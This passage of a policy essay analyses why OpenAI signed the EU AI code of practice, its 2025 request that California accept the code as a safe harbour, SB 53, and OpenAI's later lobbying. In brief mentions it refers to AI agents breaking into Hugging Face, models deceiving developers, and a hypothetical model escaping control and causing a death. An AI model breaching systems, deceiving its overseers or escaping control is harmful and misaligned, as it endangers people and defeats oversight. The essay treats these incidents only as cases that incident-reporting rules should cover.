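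OpenAI also complained in the post that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and said it was time to "flip the script" in favour of people who build things. It asked the EU to assess how its rules might affect the supply of energy and training data. The request about data is striking because the same post promised to sign a code with a copyright chapter. A company that regards rules as a burden would be expected to accept those in force while arguing for lighter ones.

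Six months later, OpenAI was using its signature as a selling point. *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) called trust "a precondition for AI's success in Europe" and, directly after, claimed that OpenAI was the first American AI lab to sign. In the same post, OpenAI offered governments more partnerships.

This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to grow in Europe and found the signature useful for that, but weaker evidence that it needed the signature. In July, OpenAI described the rollout as happening "in parallel" and did not make any project depend on the code. Its public affairs staff could have used the same sales pitch to present a decision that others in the company had made for different reasons.

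### Why the same incentives did not persuade Meta

Meta also has a large European business and must obey the Act. Its maximum fine, based on early 2026 revenue, is about $6.8 billion, roughly seventeen times OpenAI's $392 million. If companies signed mainly to avoid fines, Meta should have been keener to sign than OpenAI.

The best reply is that OpenAI's business customers ask how it tests its models, while few of Meta's advertisers ask Meta the same question. Most of the other large companies that sell access to models also signed the whole code. xAI is an exception, but the pattern still supports the estimate above that customers matter more than fines.

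### Promises that others can hold against OpenAI

By signing, OpenAI gave the AI Office, journalists and campaigners a list of specific promises to check. Meta, which did not sign, never committed to defining measurable levels of harmful manipulation, so nobody could accuse it of breaking that commitment. A lawyer concerned only with limiting risk might have advised OpenAI to follow most of the code without signing it.

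But staying outside the code would not have removed the comparison, because OpenAI would have had to defend its approach to manipulation either way. It can also withdraw from the code. The promises do put its reputation at risk, since critics can now quote them, and the $6 million does not include that risk.

### Why OpenAI did not wait

No fines were possible until August 2026, so OpenAI could have spent the year watching how the AI Office treated signatories, then signed in the last month if the terms looked good. By then it would also have known how much compliance cost.

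Signing early had advantages, however. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, and signatories could expect patience from the AI Office during the first year. An early signature also earned more publicity and let OpenAI present itself to European governments as the first American lab to sign. Because signatories can leave, OpenAI kept most of its options open.

The objection is still a good argument against the idea that OpenAI signed in July 2025 out of fear of enforcement. It is weaker if OpenAI wanted to reassure customers and officials, who were making decisions about AI suppliers that year.

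### What OpenAI's later conduct suggests

A company following a compliance strategy is likely to do the work when somebody can penalise it for not doing so, and to move more slowly on measures that only the code requires, especially those outsiders cannot easily check. It is also likely to advertise its signature and help customers with their own compliance, because both support sales.

Much of the record fits the view that OpenAI signed as a compliance strategy. OpenAI published overdue training summaries only in the weeks before the AI Office's powers began, and its public framework still falls short of the code on manipulation and outside evaluators. It also provides customers preparing for the Act with model documentation, safety information and guidance on verification tools.

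A compliance strategy explains OpenAI's offer in May 2026 to let the Commission examine a new model less well. The AI Office could not yet demand that access, so a company that wanted only to do the minimum required had no need to offer it. OpenAI may have hoped for goodwill or new customers.

The late summaries also weaken part of the explanation, because a company looking for the safest way to comply would have published them on time. OpenAI seems to have cared more about keeping costs and disclosures low than about complying safely while the AI Office could not fine it.

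## Signing as an argument for regulatory equivalence in the United States

On 11 August 2025, a month after announcing that it would sign the code, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature as compliance with the state's own AI rules. This suggests another reason for signing. A company that has accepted a demanding European code can tell American lawmakers that it is already under supervision and needs no more. But this explains the decision only if OpenAI had this argument in mind in July.

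### Four ways to spare a company double rules

OpenAI has asked American governments for several kinds of relief, which are easy to confuse:

- Harmonisation means that governments write similar rules while each continues to enforce its own. If California and the EU set the same deadline for the same incidents, a developer can write one report, but it must send it to both, and either can punish it for being late.
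- Mutual recognition means that two governments accept each other's checks. An evaluator with EU approval could test a model once, and California would accept the result. In return, the EU would accept results from evaluators with Californian approval.
- A safe harbour is a provision that treats a company as compliant with a law once it meets a stated condition. California could decide on its own that any developer following the code has met the state's requirements. The EU would not have to agree or offer anything in return.
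- Federal pre-emption means that national law overrides state law. If Congress regulated the risks of advanced models and barred the states from doing the same, California could no longer enforce its own rules on those risks, whether or not it agreed.

Regulatory equivalence is the claim that meeting one government's rules should count as meeting another's. Mutual recognition and many safe harbours are based on it. The claim is easier to defend when the two sets of rules have been harmonised, and unnecessary when one pre-empts the other.

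The effect of a safe harbour depends almost entirely on what a company must do to qualify. California can at least ask whether a company followed the code if that is the requirement, but it has almost nothing to check if the company only has to sign.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), recommended to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that the state avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" between its requirements and those of similar democratic governments. He proposed that California consider developers compliant with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the code) or when they make a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

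OpenAI had signed the Code and had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for abilities that matter to national security. Either step would have been enough for regulatory equivalence.

Lehane referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" without naming a bill, but he most likely meant SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced models. His main request was for a safe harbour. He did not limit it to particular duties, so as he worded it, signing the code would have satisfied all of them. Elsewhere in the letter he asked California to integrate the code's provisions into "any compliance pathway", which could mean only harmonising the two sets of rules.

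He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies can better afford, and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California environmental review law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. If Newsom liked the idea, OpenAI would consider being the first to sign a "California Approach".

Lehane's letter misdates OpenAI's announcement. It says that OpenAI had "last week" become the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the code, but MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the announcement to 11 July, a month before the letter. MLex places OpenAI second after Mistral, which is French, so the claim to be the first American company is correct. The letter also mentions only a plan to sign, although *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial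 signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already listed OpenAI among the signatories. Most likely, someone drafted the passage in mid-July and nobody updated it.

OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a post that changed the emphasis by putting agreements with federal agencies first and the code second, with "which we also signed" in brackets. The post presented the proposal as a way to align California with national standards and, "by virtue of US leadership", emerging global ones.

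In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, one of the most detailed criticisms, the blogger nomadsvagabonds accused Lehane of calling the proposal harmonisation when he was asking for substitution. The line-by-line rebuttal is unreliable because the blogger quotes several passages that do not appear in OpenAI's copy of the letter, including one about the code's principles of "fairness". The main charge is still correct, because the letter does ask California to accept another framework in place of its own.

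### Lehane's reasoning

The letter mixes its reasons with a good deal of praise for California. In order, they are roughly these:

1. The code already imposes duties similar to those California is considering.
2. A company that signs it, or makes a safety agreement with a federal agency, will do what those duties require.
3. European and federal bodies can check this at least as well as California can.
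4. A second set of rules would therefore slow companies down without making anyone safer.

Lehane did not state the second step, but his request depends on it, because he made the signature itself the condition.

### Are the code's duties similar to California's?

The table compares the code with the final law in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | The code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
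| Publication | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework itself, with redactions the developer must justify, and a report on each new frontier model |
| Incident reporting | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
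| Which incidents | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights | Mostly those causing death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Whistleblowers | A published policy is one suggested sign of a healthy risk culture | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel with monthly updates |
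| Outside evaluation | Required by default | Large developers must disclose how far they used it |
| Enforcement | No penalty for breaking the code itself; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the state's attorney general |

Lehane was largely right about how developers should manage risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine had developers write a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS also found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It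 does not cover manipulation as a separate risk. A company that follows the whole code will therefore assess more than California requires.

The code and SB 53 differ in what they provide to the public and employees. CSIS counts publication among the elements common to all nine frameworks, but this overstates the code's requirements, since it requires public summaries only under certain conditions. The Legislature made publication central to SB 53, finding that companies' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

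Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could sign the code, send its full framework to the AI Office and decide that a public summary is unnecessary. Californians would then be unable to read any of the framework, and their attorney general could not object. An engineer in San Francisco whom the company fired for warning about a model would also lose the protection of SB 53. CSIS points out that Europe has a separate directive on whistleblowers, but it would probably do little for an employee in California.

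The difference between the duties became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but it triggered no duty under California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That law's definition of an incident generally requires death, injury or damage on a very large scale.

In August 2025, Lehane compared the code with a stricter version of SB 53 than the one that became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists provisions that they later removed or weakened. The earlier bill required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and made developers publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. The code's outside evaluations only partly match those audits, because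 an evaluator tests a model while an auditor checks whether the company obeyed the rules.

Lehane claimed only that the code resembled "many" of California's planned requirements, which was true, but that partial overlap does not justify an exemption from all of them.

### Does signing show that a company complies?

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signatories only as signalling "their intent to adhere", and even adherence brings no presumption of conformity. California would therefore have given the code more legal force than the EU does. The state would also have kept fewer means of enforcement than the EU chose to keep, as nomadsvagabonds also argues.

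Lehane did not say whether a partial signature, such as xAI's, which covers only the safety chapter, would count. He also did not propose that a company should lose its Californian exemption if it left the code, which signatories can do at any time.

The federal alternative, a testing agreement with CAISI, was even weaker evidence of compliance. A developer could let CAISI test whether its model helps with cyberattacks and fulfill the agreement without publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers.

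Lehane's proposal let developers qualify for the safe harbour through a federal agreement instead of following the code, and a company that disliked the code would have chosen that option. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made evaluation agreements with CAISI by mid-2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier. All five could have claimed the exemption without signing the code. This weakens what could have been the best argument for the proposal. If following the code had been the only way to qualify, Meta, which is based in California, would have had a reason to reconsider its refusal to sign. The state might have gained from that, since the code is stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation.

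### Can California enforce a promise made to Brussels?

California cannot directly enforce a company's promise to follow the EU code. Its attorney general enforces state law, and the AI Office has no duty to share signatories' confidential reports with the state. If the Office decided not to pursue a company, California could hardly intervene, because its own law would already treat that company as compliant.

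The Legislature could have solved part of this by making adherence to the code the condition and requiring companies to send the state copies of their European reports. California's lawyers would then have had to interpret a European document, and each revision of the code could have changed companies' duties in California without a vote in the state.

SB 53 makes some of OpenAI's European promises enforceable, though in a way Lehane did not propose. California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. OpenAI now uses one document for both laws, so a commitment it included to satisfy the code could also bind it in California, at least if the commitment concerns catastrophic risk.

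Lehane wrote that national bodies can carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information. The blogger accepts that California should not test models against classified biological threats. Lehane's point is sound but mostly irrelevant to SB 53, which does not require state officials to test models. The law requires companies to publish documents, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, and a state can enforce these duties with lawyers and staff who read the reports.

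### OpenAI's case against duplicated rules

The complaint about duplication is a strong one in an emergency. If a developer learned on 1 March that a model had escaped its control and caused a patient's death, the code would require a first report by 11 March. SB 53 would require one by 16 March, or within 24 hours if more lives were in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, would require one within 72 hours, by 4 March. The people who understand the model best would have to prepare reports for three authorities that use different definitions while still trying to contain it.

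Laws in more states could make this worse. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in American states in March 2025 and about 1,000 in August. Most had little to do with advanced models, and many bills never become law, but companies still have to track them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* supports OpenAI's concern, warning that the United States could lose its lead over China because of a patchwork of restrictive state laws. Even Anthropic, which backed SB 53, told legislators that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork. The Legislature accepted the same reasoning on a smaller scale when it used SB 53 to override new city and county rules on catastrophic risk.

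However, SB 53 probably adds little work for a company that already follows the code. Developers can put the required information about a new model in a system card, and OpenAI was already publishing system cards. The bill's maximum penalty in August 2025 was also only $10 million, while OpenAI's maximum EU fine, based on its 2024 revenue, was about $111 million. OpenAI may have cared more about the precedent, since Lehane wanted California to create "a national model for states to follow".

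His other arguments are weaker. He said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. But the leading Chinese developers have not signed the code either, so this objection would largely apply to the rules OpenAI had just accepted as well. The bill already exempted developers with revenue below $100 million from its main duties, and legislators later raised the limit to $500 million. CEQA is a poor comparison because SB 53 has no project-by-project review and does not require developers to get the state's permission to release a model.

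### What California accepted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law includes a form of equivalence, but only for federal rules and only for incident reporting.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell the Office that it intends to follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as compliant with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates SB 53. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

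The clause avoids the main faults in Lehane's proposal. Companies have to meet the other standard rather than just sign up to it, California can still punish them if they don't, and the exemption covers only one duty. The Assembly committee thought the clause might lead to a national standard for reporting incidents. It did not connect the clause with OpenAI's letter, and there is no public evidence that the letter led to the clause.

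California's SB 53 does not mention the code or treat signing it as equivalent to compliance. Large developers must describe how they incorporate "international standards" into their frameworks, and OpenAI could cite the code there. The state's technology department must also consider international thresholds when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Neither provision releases a signatory from any duty. The end of SB 53 weighs against equivalence, because it states that the law's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws.

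### From the safe harbour to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web. Accounts of its earlier position differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says that OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but the Assembly committee lists it as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The letter helps reconcile these accounts. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but it asked the governor for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on the company. It had openly opposed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

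Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the new strategy OpenAI had adopted by the spring of 2026. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane was lobbying for similar safety laws in a "critical mass" of states. He called this "reverse federalism" because the states would agree on common rules first and Congress would adopt them later. Gizmodo described it more critically as an effort to make the patchwork of state laws as favourable as possible.

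In the terms used above, reverse federalism is harmonisation followed by pre-emption. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes both steps. It recommends that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, give CAISI a formal role, and then override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal came out on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

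OpenAI mentions the code once in the proposal, listing American companies' signatures among the "building blocks" of a safety framework, alongside their voluntary commitments to the White House and work with British testers. It does not ask Congress to accept the code in place of American rules. It comes closest to equivalence when it asks for common standards that would make audits "interoperable" across jurisdictions, so that one audit could serve several governments. That would be closer to mutual recognition, and an auditor would still have to check what the company had done.

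OpenAI also wrote in the proposal that liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors". That passage is about who pays when a model causes severe harm, so it does not reverse the earlier letter to Newsom, which was about complying with regulations.

In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) went further and argued that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing matching laws. This would prepare the way for a global framework led by the United States, which would set the standard for other countries to join. Lehane repeated his 2025 argument that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, but he no longer suggested that California should accept a standard from Europe, and he did not mention the code.

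### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

On 21 August 2026, about a year after the letter, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and reaching confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules for the whole development process, where the Hugging Face break-in had just exposed a gap.

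Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request, saying that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. But he found OpenAI's claim that it had supported the law "a little funny", given its behavior at the time. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules.

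Another objection was commercial. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had made a similar point in its August 2025 post, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. The risk to small companies depends on how California drafts the amendment. Most start-ups would be exempt if the new duties applied only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold.

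The request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators could still act on it. In September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four other Californian bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but did not say when that support began. He still wanted states to converge on common rules, but said harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He also called for mandatory federal rules and "compatible" international standards, again without mentioning the code.

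### A motive in July 2025, or a use found later?

OpenAI's main American policy documents show how briefly it relied on the code as a substitute for domestic rules:

| Date | Document | What OpenAI wanted | Role of EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Federal pre-emption in return for voluntary cooperation | An unwelcome model for state laws |
| August 2025 | Letter to Newsom | A safe harbour from state requirements | Signing the code would be enough |
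| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Matching state laws, then pre-emption | An example of existing cooperation |
| July 2026 | Lehane's article | A national standard and a US-led global framework | Code not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Lehane's article | Mandatory federal rules and compatible international standards | Code not mentioned |

The March 2025 submission is the best evidence that OpenAI was already looking for this kind of bargain. In it, Lehane (2025) proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on testing and security in exchange for relief from state rules on advanced models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of the rules he wanted to avoid, and conceded in a footnote that this would need an act of Congress. Five months later, in the letter to Newsom, OpenAI offered California much the same exchange, with the code as an additional way to qualify.

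In OpenAI's March submission, however, Lehane had complained that some state laws were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" and could impose burdensome requirements. He also criticised the EU's copyright opt-outs, which the code later asked signatories to respect. The submission shows that OpenAI wanted relief from state law, but gives no sign that it expected to get it through the EU.

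The timing in July is more suggestive. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer, so OpenAI needed another way to limit state regulation. On 9 July, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill for the largest AI companies. OpenAI announced its decision to sign the code two days later. Its policy staff almost certainly knew about the new bill, and if the words "last week" were left over from an early draft, they were already planning to use the code in California within days of the announcement.

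The date of Wiener's amendments is weak evidence of why OpenAI signed. The final code came out the day before OpenAI's announcement, which explains the timing just as well. OpenAI gave only European reasons in its announcement and did not mention American law. This omission is only weak evidence that American law played no part, since a company would have little reason to tell the AI Office that it hoped to use the code to escape rules elsewhere.

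Lehane's request is better evidence against the idea that OpenAI signed in July to win an exemption in California. Under his terms, a federal agreement was enough, so OpenAI could have made the same argument there without signing the code. By signing, it made new promises in Europe and gained a second way to qualify for an exemption that California might never grant. The code was also awkward to cite in Washington, where the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. This may be why OpenAI moved the code behind the federal agreements in its August post.

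OpenAI also gave up the argument quickly. If it had signed largely to win equivalence, it would probably have made the same request in New York or Congress, or defended it after California declined. Its later proposals contain no such request. Most likely, OpenAI already wanted relief from state laws, signed the code for other reasons, and then realized within days or weeks that signing might help. Records of its internal discussions before 11 July could show that someone had made the connection earlier.
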